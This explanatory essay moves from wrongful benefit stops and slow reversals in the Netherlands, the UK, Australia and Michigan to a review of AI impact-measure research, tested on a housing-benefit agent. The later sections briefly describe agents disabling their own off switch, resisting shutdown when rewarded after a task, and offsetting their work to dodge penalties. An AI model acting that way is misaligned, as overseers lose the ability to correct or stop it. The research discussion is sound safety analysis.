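The ministry will not ask for the money back, as Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports. Many recipients will have spent it years ago, and demanding €30,000 from each of 20,000 parents would closely resemble the original scandal. The compensation has therefore itself become an irreversible administrative action. The mistaken recognitions also contributed to delays in helping real victims.

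Wrongful refusals are harder to count than wrongful payments because they leave no payment to audit. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State ruled in the case of a woman who had asked for compensation for being labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The agency had refused because it found no sign of the label in its systems. She objected that she had too little information to check this.

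A label could be in any of several systems, and the agency has changed how it searches them over the years, most recently in March 2026. The court had staff demonstrate the search at a hearing. It ruled that the agency must provide certain parts of the debt-collection file but need not hand over all of it. For instance, if the file shows that the tax office refused a personal repayment plan for some other reason, the parent must get those documents. If the file contains nothing about any repayment plan, the agency must explain where and how it searched and respond to what the parent has said, rather than just answer "no label". In this woman's case, the agency has ten weeks to investigate and decide again.

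Parents have complained throughout about access to their files. A member of parliament recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026) that parents went to the tax office in November 2019 to ask for their records, and that the state secretary at the time promised the records within a month. Parliament was still debating the missing files more than six years later.

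In both disputes, the outcome depended on how the office interpreted a gap in its records. With the stop letters, it assumed that the records were incomplete and decided in the parent's favour. With the label, it took an empty search result as proof that there had been no label and decided against the parent. Either assumption may be reasonable in a particular file, but applying the first to everyone led the government to pay people who had no claim, and applying the second to everyone may have led it to refuse people with valid claims.

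The government made this worse by rushing to pay after years of delay, because looking up a letter in each file would have slowed the first payments. It might have done better to pay a smaller sum at once and check the letter records before paying the rest. An AI agent could do such a search in minutes, but it would have to report which systems it had searched and treat an empty result as weak evidence if the label might have been in a system it could not open.

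### The state's liability to the children

Also on 25 November, the district court in The Hague ruled on the claim by the children of the mother who lost her home twice. The state had already accepted liability to the mother but argued that this gave her children no right to damages. It also argued that they had received help under a separate scheme for victims' children, from which two of them had got €8,000 and the third €6,000.

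The court partly agreed. The rules the tax office had broken protect the parent who applies for the benefit and do not cover the kind of harm the children described. But the court held that the state had also breached an unwritten duty of care towards the children. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the government must weigh a child's interests in any decision that affects the child. These children depended on the family's income, and after eight years of large recoveries the state could have foreseen how another would harm them.

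The finding of foreseeability is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone designing an AI agent. The tax office needed very little outside information to foresee the consequences. It knew there were children because the benefit paid for their childcare, that the income was modest because the mother also received housing benefit, and how much it had already taken. An official who handled one year's recovery at a time might never have added up the amounts for all eight years. An agent could do so before every new recovery and refer the case to a person once the total passed a set share of the household's income.

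The court stressed, however, that the case was exceptional even within the scandal and that the state is not automatically liable to other victims' children. It has not yet set the amount of compensation. There were signs that other problems in the family had also harmed the children, so the court will hold a hearing on how to proceed. It also urged the two sides to settle.

A spokesperson for Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the repair, said the ministry was studying the judgment. On 3 December, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked about it and the label ruling in written questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. No appeal had been reported by then. This is weak evidence of the state's intentions, because the judgment was interim, and in Dutch civil cases a party can usually appeal against an interim judgment only together with the final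 one.

### The last chance to avoid each harm

Most of these harms had a last point at which a fairly ordinary decision would still have prevented them. The table lists those points, using the earlier €12,000 debt as an example where it helps.

| Harm | Last chance to avoid it | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A parent gives up work because childcare is too expensive | Before the first missed payment | Keep paying while the parent sends in documents |
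| A €12,000 debt over €300 | When the tax office sets the year's entitlement | Count the costs that the parent can prove |
| Rent or healthcare money goes missing | Before the tax office takes the debt out of other benefits | Leave those benefits alone while the debt is in dispute |
| The family loses its home | While it can still catch up on the rent or mortgage | A repayment plan that it can afford, whatever the label |
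| A child goes into care mainly because of the debts | Before the court orders the placement | Pause recovery and help the family with its debts |
| A person who is not a victim gets €30,000 | Before the payment | Check the letter records |

The tax office alone controlled the first three of these decisions. It could still help prevent the loss of a home, but by then a landlord or bank also had a say. Judges and child protection workers decided whether to place a child in care, and they may not have known that the debt was false.

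Getting the early decisions right would also have cost little. In the example, another month of benefit costs €1,000, which the tax office loses if the parent was not entitled to it and never pays it back. The flat payment to a recognised victim is 30 times as much. If a month of checking would have caught the mistakes, paying every suspected parent during that month would have cost the government less than stopping all their benefits immediately, as long as at least one stop in 30 was wrongful. This comparison leaves out the extra damages, the staff who assess them and what the families went through.

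## How often, and how fast, wrongful closures are reversed

Wrongful stops can be far more common than one in 30. In 2025 the UK suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants, and about 61 percent of those whose cases have closed were entitled to it. An AI agent that treats a stop as reversible needs to know both how often stops are wrongful and how often wrongful stops are reversed in time. Offices seldom measure the second rate. They are more likely to publish how many people got their payments back or won an appeal, but neither figure gives that rate.

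### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, the Home Office matched airline data against HMRC's records and flagged claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public-spending watchdog, the data had known gaps. They included cancelled trips and missed the return of anyone who flew out but came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border.

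In a 2024 pilot, staff first checked payroll records and dropped 527 of 4,183 matches because the claimant was still working in the UK. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, so it moved the payroll check, which it judged too complicated for them, to the end of the process. From August to October 2025, it suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked the claimant to prove UK residence. Staff rather than software made each decision to suspend. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page form with 73 questions.

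A letter from HMRC's chief executive to members of parliament (Marks, 2026) gives the monthly outcomes. The share of claimants found ineligible changed substantially between months.

| Date | Cases closed | Eligible | Ineligible | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
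| February 2026 | 23,300 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 23,700 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

HMRC resolved the easy cases first. After complaints reached the press in October, it brought back a simpler payroll check, which automatically restored 5,327 payments, and let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone. About 5,600 cases were still open in January, and HMRC deemed those claimants to have left the country because they had not answered its letters or calls, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The number of claimants classed as ineligible then rose by 4,600 in February, so HMRC probably classed about half of the final total as ineligible because they had not replied.

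Silence is better evidence of a correct decision here than it was in Robodebt, since a parent who still lives in the UK and has just lost a payment has good reason to call. But it isn't proof, and the ineligible total fell by about 300 between March and July as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent in more evidence. The National Audit Office thinks that accepting a phone call without documents made eligibility easier to confirm, so HMRC probably also confirmed some parents who were ineligible.

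HMRC's own count also changed. In January it reported 17,000 payments restored and 1,109 claimants found non-compliant. The later table gives 13,100 and 5,000 for the same month. Both total about 18,100, so HMRC seems to have reclassified almost 4,000 closed cases. The share of wrongful suspensions was 94 percent based on the figures reported in January and 61 percent based on the July figures.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average, but its weekly figures allow a rough estimate. It had opened half of the enquiries by about 10 October, and by mid-November it had finished 76 percent of those that ended in the claimant's favour. So the typical wait was probably about a month, after which eligible claimants received back pay. About 7 percent of them, or 1,000 people, were still waiting at the end of December.

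The travel data was very unreliable for claimants in Northern Ireland, where 744 of the 826 people under enquiry (90 percent) were eligible.

HMRC now gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. By 27 July it had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries, and almost half of the claimants in those closed cases were ineligible. Marks presents this as better than the earlier 39 percent. It may well be, since the payroll check is back, but only 16 percent of the new cases had closed, and early closures in the first rollout were a very poor guide to the final result.

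### Australian jobseekers: unlawful or merely wrong

Australians on jobseeker payments have to complete tasks such as applying for work. Someone who fails to do so eight times without a reasonable excuse can lose the payment, and then has to reapply and go four weeks without money, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations page *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, without properly using the discretion the law required.

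All 985 were unlawful, but the department used a narrower test for compensation. It compensated only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68 percent, and 604 of them had received an average of about A$1,445, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman called the narrower test unfair, partly because people had unlawfully lost the money they lived on, even if a lawful decision might have gone the same way.

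The department's test comes closer to measuring how many people should have kept their payment, which is the more relevant figure for an agent. But it relied heavily on old records, and the Ombudsman found that the background notes officials worked from were often minimal and generic. The department invited the roughly 310 people it had not compensated to send more information, but only 54 had done so.

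Repayment was slow. The department paused these cancellations in July 2024 but did not write to the people affected until June 2025, more than three years after the first cancellation.

A separate fault probably affected far more people. When the government suspends a payment, the jobseeker has four weeks to get back in touch before it is cancelled. From December 2020 the software counted those weeks from the wrong date, so cancellations generally came too early. The department noticed the error in September 2024, while changing the system for another reason, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. The Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations at more than 300,000.

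The department began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, the same month it resumed these cancellations. A written statement will usually be enough to claim for the lost payments. Anyone who claims more than A$250 for other losses, such as rent arrears or medical costs, needs evidence. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* acknowledges that some of these decisions are years old.

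### Michigan reviewed the people who had not appealed

Unlike the other cases, Michigan's MiDAS system provides a check on people who never objected. One fault, similar to Robodebt's, was that it spread earnings across an entire quarter, according to lawyers quoted by Bridge Michigan. The state then took money from people's pay and tax refunds, according to its *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

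An explainer from the University of Michigan (2024) gives the system's error rate as 93 percent. That figure comes from a first internal review, which found that the state had falsely accused nearly 21,000 workers over 22 months. In 2017 the state finished a wider review of findings against people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, as reported in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The state's small business association published the breakdown in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*:

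| How the state had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The investigators' cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure how much a human check helped. A 44 percent error rate after a human check is still alarming. If Michigan had judged the system only by appeals, it would have counted all 43,928 wrongful findings as correct.

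The class action covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 who qualified for a share of the $20 million settlement, only 3,206 (39 percent) filed a claim, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, even though everyone who filed was due to receive more than the state had taken. Some of the others may have moved, died or never seen the notice, so a low number of claims doesn't mean that few people were harmed. HMRC made a similar inference when it pointed out that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, but its claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything.

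### Medicaid and how far back cover can go

In 2025 Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, who was eligible, because of an error in the state's benefits system. It took her months of pushback to get the decision reversed, and she wanted to give up several times even though she is a former bank manager who is good with technology (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). Several states use software run by the consultancy Deloitte to assess eligibility for millions of people. Errors in the software have wrongly deprived people of coverage and can take years to fix (Pradhan and Liss, 2025, *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*).

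A faster and much larger reversal took place in 2023. States must renew Medicaid cover regularly, and federal rules require them to first try to confirm each person's eligibility from data they already hold. In about 30 states, the software tested whole households rather than each person. If a parent's income had risen above the limit for adults but the child still qualified under the higher limit for children, the software should have renewed the child's cover and asked only the parent for information. Instead, it sent the family a form and dropped both if nobody returned it.

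At the end of August 2023, CMS told states to look for this fault, and in September it announced that nearly half a million people would get their coverage back without having to appeal. By then, people whose coverage had ended in the spring had spent months uninsured, or believing they were.

How much of a gap in Medicaid coverage the state can fill afterwards depends on how the person regains coverage. If the state accepts that it ended coverage wrongly, or the person wins a hearing, federal rules require the state to correct the mistake back to the date of the wrongful action. If the person instead applies again, the new coverage can start at most three months before the month of the application. For applications from January 2027, a 2025 federal law cuts this to one month for adults who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, and to two months for most other people.

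Suppose a state wrongly ends a woman's coverage on 1 March 2027. She goes into hospital in April, learns of the closure when the bill arrives, and reapplies in July. Under the old limit, her new coverage would have reached back to April and paid the bill. Under the new limit, it starts in May or June, depending on her group, and she owes the hospital. If the state corrected its mistake instead, she would be covered from 1 March. An AI agent that answered her call by helping her fill in a new application could therefore leave her with a permanent debt from an error that could have been corrected, especially if she then missed the appeal deadline.

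The shorter limits also come as most states introduce work requirements for some adults on Medicaid, so the same software will have more to check. In October 2025, senators wrote to four contractors, warning that error-prone technology would cause people to lose coverage.

### Closed accounts and appeals run by AI

Online accounts often contain things the customer values. In October 2026 TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* reported that Meta had told Jasmine Ault it had permanently disabled her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of photos, posts and contacts. She could reach only chatbots, and Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

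A single complaint cannot show how often platforms wrongly close accounts, and this one mostly gives the customer's side. But an account closure, like the housing-benefit suspension, can become irreversible with time. Once the company deletes the customer's photos, reopening the account does not restore them, so an agent would need to know the deletion date before closing it. Closing a bank account causes harm sooner, because a standing order can fail and leave the rent unpaid even if the bank hands over the balance.

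An appeal, like the manual checks in Robodebt, adds little unless the reviewer gets new information. The Ombudsman quotes department figures for mid-2024 on Services Australia's assessments of whether jobseekers were capable of meeting their requirements. When the agency found that someone was not capable, 61 percent of those findings rested on information the person had newly disclosed to an interviewer. An AI reviewer could also ask for such information, and might have more time to listen to the answers.

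### How a 90 percent success rate can leave most errors standing

In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 housing-benefit closures are wrongful. Suppose that 30 people appeal and 27 of them win, because most people who appeal have a good case.

| | Wrongful closures | Correct closures | All closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Reversed | 27 | 0 | 27 |
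| Still closed | 173 | 800 | 973 |

The agent wrongly closes 200 of 1,000 cases. Of 30 appeals, 27 succeed, so 173 of the errors, or 86.5 percent, stand. A critic could cite the 90 percent success rate on appeal as evidence that nearly all the agent's decisions are wrong, and the office could reply that only 2.7 percent of closures needed reversing. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true error rate, which is 20 percent.

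People who appeal also differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to entitlement. In the jobseeker interviews that the Ombudsman observed, the outcome depended most on whether people could argue their own case and were willing to share personal details with an official they had never met. Of the people in the 964 unlawful cases, 24 percent had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, and 46 percent were First Nations people, compared with 16 percent of those using the employment service. If the people most often wronged are also the least likely to appeal, appeals will miss the worst mistakes.

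The office can estimate how many unappealed closures are wrongful with fairly little work, by drawing a random sample and having a caseworker investigate each one. In the example, 173 of the 970 unappealed closures are wrongful, so a sample of 100 would turn up about 18, and usually between 11 and 25, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The caseworker would have to ring the claimant or the employer rather than just reread the file.

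A count of reversals doesn't show how long people waited or what happened to them in the meantime. Before the unlawful cancellations came to light, the Australian department had found three other IT faults that wrongly reduced or cancelled payments or left people exposed to penalties. The faults affected 1,326 people, and the department had repaid about 1,280 of them (97 percent) by February 2025, according to DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement*. But one fault had run from July 2018 to August 2023, so some people may have waited more than five years for their money. InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts* reported that ten people had died after receiving incorrect penalties. They could no longer benefit from a repayment, though the report does not show that the penalties caused their deaths.

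The reversal rate for the housing-benefit agent should therefore count only closures reversed before the rent is due, 14 days after the closure. If nine of the 27 successful appellants get their money by then, the office has reversed 4.5 percent of its wrongful closures in time, even though 90 percent of appeals succeed.

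## Impact measures: putting a number on side effects

A reversal rate measures harm after it has happened, but an AI agent about to close a claim needs an estimate beforehand. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build such an estimate into the agent's goals. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world, which the agent treats as a penalty when it chooses what to do. This approach is appealing because nobody has to list in advance everything the agent must leave alone. Impact measures did well in small simulated worlds, but they can assign a penalty of exactly zero to wrongly stopping someone's benefits.

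### States, actions and value

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a set of states, each describing everything the model includes at one moment. An action moves the world from one state to another, sometimes partly at random. The agent receives rewards as it acts, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 now.

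Designers tend to reward the task and leave out the rest. If a robot's only reward is for crossing a room quickly, it has no reason to go round a vase that stands in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the proposed remedies into a common form:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the action, and *s′* is the baseline state, usually the one the world would be in without the action. The deviation *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *β* sets how much weight that difference gets. The robot goes round the vase because the reward for saving a few seconds is smaller than the penalty for breaking it. An agent will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough, which a strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent.

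The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one. A benefits agent with this penalty could send a claimant a letter, which nobody can unsend, and then close the claim without any further penalty.

### Relative reachability and the three-state claim

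To make the penalty grow with the damage, Krakovna and colleagues proposed looking at every state and asking how much harder it has become to reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of *γ*^*N* that any course of action achieves

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and *R* is the best available chance of ever arriving. Relative reachability is the average loss over all |*S*| states:

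*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *y*. The "max" means that only losses count, so a gain for one state can't cancel a loss for another.

The housing-benefit claim needs only three states to show what this does. A household can be paid and housed, stopped and housed, or evicted. The agent can stop a payment or reinstate it. A household that is paid stays that way if the agent does nothing. A household whose payment has stopped loses its home at the next step unless somebody acts, and eviction is permanent. Without discounting, the reachabilities are these:

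| From | To paid and housed | To stopped and housed | To evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid and housed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stopped and housed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evicted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the household that is still paid and housed. Relative to it, an eviction gets a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. Stopping the payment gets a penalty of 0, because the agent can still reinstate it and every state remains reachable. Like the claim "we can always reopen it", the 0 correctly describes what the agent could do, but in the earlier example the office reversed only 4.5 percent of wrongful closures before the rent was due.

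Discounting helps a little. With *γ* at 0.9, getting back to "paid and housed" takes one step and is worth 0.9 instead of 1, so the penalty for the stop is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The penalty for the eviction is 0.63, 19 times as much.

The eviction may also go unpenalized, depending on the baseline. A stepwise baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step. When the agent stops the payment, the penalty is 0, as before. At the next step the agent does nothing and the household loses its home. The baseline for that step is also to do nothing, which leads to the same eviction, so the penalty is 0 again.

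The usual fix is an inaction rollout. At the moment of the stop, the agent simulates two futures in which it takes no further action, one with the stop and one without, and compares them at every later step. With the same discount factor of 0.9 applied to the simulated steps and no discount on reachability, the moment of the stop gets a weight of 0.1 and everything after it gets 0.9. The penalty for the stop is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. This works only if the agent's model of the world includes the link from a missed payment to an eviction, and any estimate of that link is uncertain.

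Without housing in the description, the file has only two states, "paid" and "stopped", and the agent can move between them at will. Every undiscounted penalty is then 0, whatever the baseline and however far ahead the agent simulates, because even an evicted household's record can go back to "paid". Most benefit databases are closer to this version than to the one with three states.

Adding detail to the model can also distort the penalty. Suppose the model replaces the single evicted state with ten addresses that an evicted household might move between. The household has still lost access to only two states, but there are now 12 in total, so the penalty for the eviction falls from 2/3 to 2/12, or about 0.17, even though the household has lost the same home. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which would fix this, but somebody would then have to decide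 how much a home is worth.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of other goals that the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. For auxiliary goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

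penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the goals' units don't matter, and *λ* has the same role as *β*. The idea is that a designer who has specified the wrong goal will want to correct it later. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including the right one, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals should also remain able to pursue the one it eventually receives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later formalised this as a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only after it has begun to act.

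An agent that expects new instructions may still take irreversible steps, depending on the person giving the instructions. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) simulated a robot helping a human whose goal kept moving. When the human acted randomly or only roughly optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. When the human acted optimally, the robot rarely took any. The simulated worlds had only two or four locations, so the results are a reason not to assume that such an agent will avoid irreversible steps, but they don't predict how agents will behave in office software.

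The vertical bars in the formula mean that attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It does so because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent disable its own off switch, which would greatly increase its ability. But penalising gains can also discourage a rescue. Suppose a payment has stopped and the household will lose its home at the next step. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each of the three states, reinstating the payment leaves all three within reach, while doing nothing leaves only one. The average change is 2/3, so the penalty for preventing the eviction is as large as the penalty under relative reachability for the eviction itself. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes.

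Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus. The agent earns extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could complete possible future tasks:

bonus(*s*) = *β* × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the chance that task *i* comes next, *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well the agent could do it from state *s*, and *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − *γ* until then. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all the tasks are equally likely. The agent gets credit for a task only if an imaginary second agent, which had followed the baseline from the beginning, could also have completed it. This is meant to stop the agent from preserving things that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic environment, the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. Without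 discounting, and with *β* and *D* set to 1, the bonus in the benefit example is 1 for either of the housed states and 1/3 after an eviction, so the difference is again 2/3.

### Results in gridworlds, 2018 to 2020

Researchers tested these methods in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Each world gave the agent one chance to do something unwanted. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone. In others, a vase stands on the shortest path, or the agent must push a box aside without wedging it in a corner. The table uses results from the future-tasks paper to show the average number of unwanted acts per run.

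| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| The same, learned approximately | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

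Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the start fails when the task requires an irreversible action. The agent loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to avoid other side effects and can take the shortest path. The future-tasks bonus avoids this problem, but it needs the baseline to stop the agent from interfering with the sushi. The exact calculation was too large to run on a puzzle with three boxes, and the approximate one left about one side effect per run.

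Turner and colleagues tested the methods in five gridworlds, including one in which the agent could disable its off switch. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, while relative reachability in its original form failed two. They attributed the difference mainly to the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass too if it had both. Surprisingly, attainable utility preservation worked with random auxiliary goals. The standard set-up had 30 of them, but five were enough for good behaviour, which supports the idea that the same kinds of damage hinder most goals. Turner's thesis reports that the method also worked in larger environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns.

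These results established which incentives each formula creates, and they still hold, but they don't show that any formula would protect a claimant. The agents learned over thousands of practice runs in worlds where the researchers had already decided what counted as damage and put it in the state description.

### What each baseline gets wrong

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | The bad incentive | In a benefits office |
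|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that other people make | Blocking a claimant who wants to give up the benefit |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing finished work | Reopening a claim it was right to close |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Never making good an earlier action | Leaving a wrongful stop in place |

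The sushi test illustrates interference. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can bring it back, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to take the food away first. A claimant who moves in with a partner and asks the office to end the benefit also makes some states harder to reach, so the agent would have a similar reason to obstruct this ordinary choice.

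The inaction baseline removes this problem but creates offsetting, in which the agent reverses its own work to reduce the penalty. In another conveyor-belt test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase about to fall off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the saved vase counts as a deviation. With discounting, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

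Offsetting is sometimes right. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With a stepwise baseline and a rollout, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Likewise, in the three-state claim, the agent is penalized 0.6 for stopping the payment. If it reinstates the payment a moment later, it saves the household's home but the penalty is still 0.6, so the penalty gives it no incentive to correct its own mistake.

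Reopening a claim is therefore good offsetting if the stop was wrongful and bad offsetting if the stop was correct. The agent makes the same tool call in both cases. They differ in whether the claimant was entitled, which none of the baselines takes into account. Krakovna and colleagues propose handling this through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the intended result lasts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) regards offsetting as unsolved and raises three objections to this proposal: many tasks have no single finished state, a large enough lasting reward could outweigh the penalty for other harm, and an agent that is still rewarded after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

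In *Low-impact agency*, a 2023 review of this research, Naiff and Goel argue that some short-term offsetting is useful, but that reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people have since made decisions based on it. For example, reopening a benefit claim six months after it was closed could leave the claimant with an overpayment to repay if they have since started receiving a different benefit.

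All the inaction baselines also depend on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car would crash if it did nothing. Benefit offices have the same problem whenever coverage needs renewing. If a claimant's Medicaid will lapse on 30 June unless somebody processes a form, the inaction baseline already includes the loss of coverage. An agent therefore incurs no penalty for ignoring the form, and may even incur one for processing it if the penalty also counts gains.

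Even with a better baseline, a designer would still have to decide which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant with a penalty on the total mass of waste. The agent may choose a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. No value of *λ* solves this, because any value high enough to prevent the poison would also shut down the plant. They also warn that the range of useful values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers *λ* in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. In Turner and colleagues' tests, any *λ* above 1 kept the agent from ever reaching its goal.

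### Whose options the penalty counts

A more serious mismatch is that these measures count what the *agent* can still reach, rather than what the people affected can. Naiff and Goel call them "indexical" for this reason, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of future tasks and attainable utility. The distinction may not matter much for a household robot, because a vase it breaks is unusable for everyone, including the robot. It matters in a benefits office, where an agent that closes a claim loses no abilities and can reopen it with one tool call, while the claimant can no longer pay the rent.

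The penalty in the three-state example changes if it is based on the states the claimant can reach instead of those the agent can reach. Suppose the claimant can give up the benefit at any time but must appeal to get it back after a stop, and the appeal takes longer than the landlord will wait. The claimant can reach all three states while the benefit is being paid, but cannot reach "paid and housed" after the stop. The undiscounted penalty for the stop is therefore 1/3 for the claimant, compared with 0 for the agent.

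Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, developed a method that counts other people. The agent finishes its task, and other people then carry on in whatever state it has left behind. Let *V* be a value function, which gives how well someone will do from each state, and let *P*(*V*) be the probability that *V* is the right one. When the agent reaches a final state *s*, it receives

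*α*₁ × *r* + *γ* × *α*₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) *V*(*s*)

The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set the weight of the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively. The formula can use the worst case instead of the average, or it can count only losses by replacing *V*(*s*) with the lower of *V*(*s*) and the value in the starting state.

These versions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a closure makes no difference to 70 percent of claimants, costs 20 percent of them $3,000 each because the data match was wrong, and gains the other 10 percent $2,000 each because they switch to a more generous benefit. Suppose also that the agent's reward for closing the claim is worth $500, both coefficients are 1, and there is no discounting.

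| What the formula counts | Effect on the claimant | Total with the $500 reward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | −$400 | $100 | Close |
| Losses only | −$600 | −$100 | Leave open |
| The worst case | −$3,000 | −$2,500 | Leave open |

In one experiment, two agents had to make a box and shared a single key to the workshop. An agent that cared only about itself kept the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. With a coefficient slightly above 1/90 for the other agent, it gave up one more point to return the key, which raised the other's score to −33. This is a good argument for giving other people at least some weight, since even a very small weight prevented a large harm that was easy to avoid. A large weight had drawbacks in another test. With a coefficient of 10 for one neighbour, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence round her garden, and a third agent then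 had to take a longer route.

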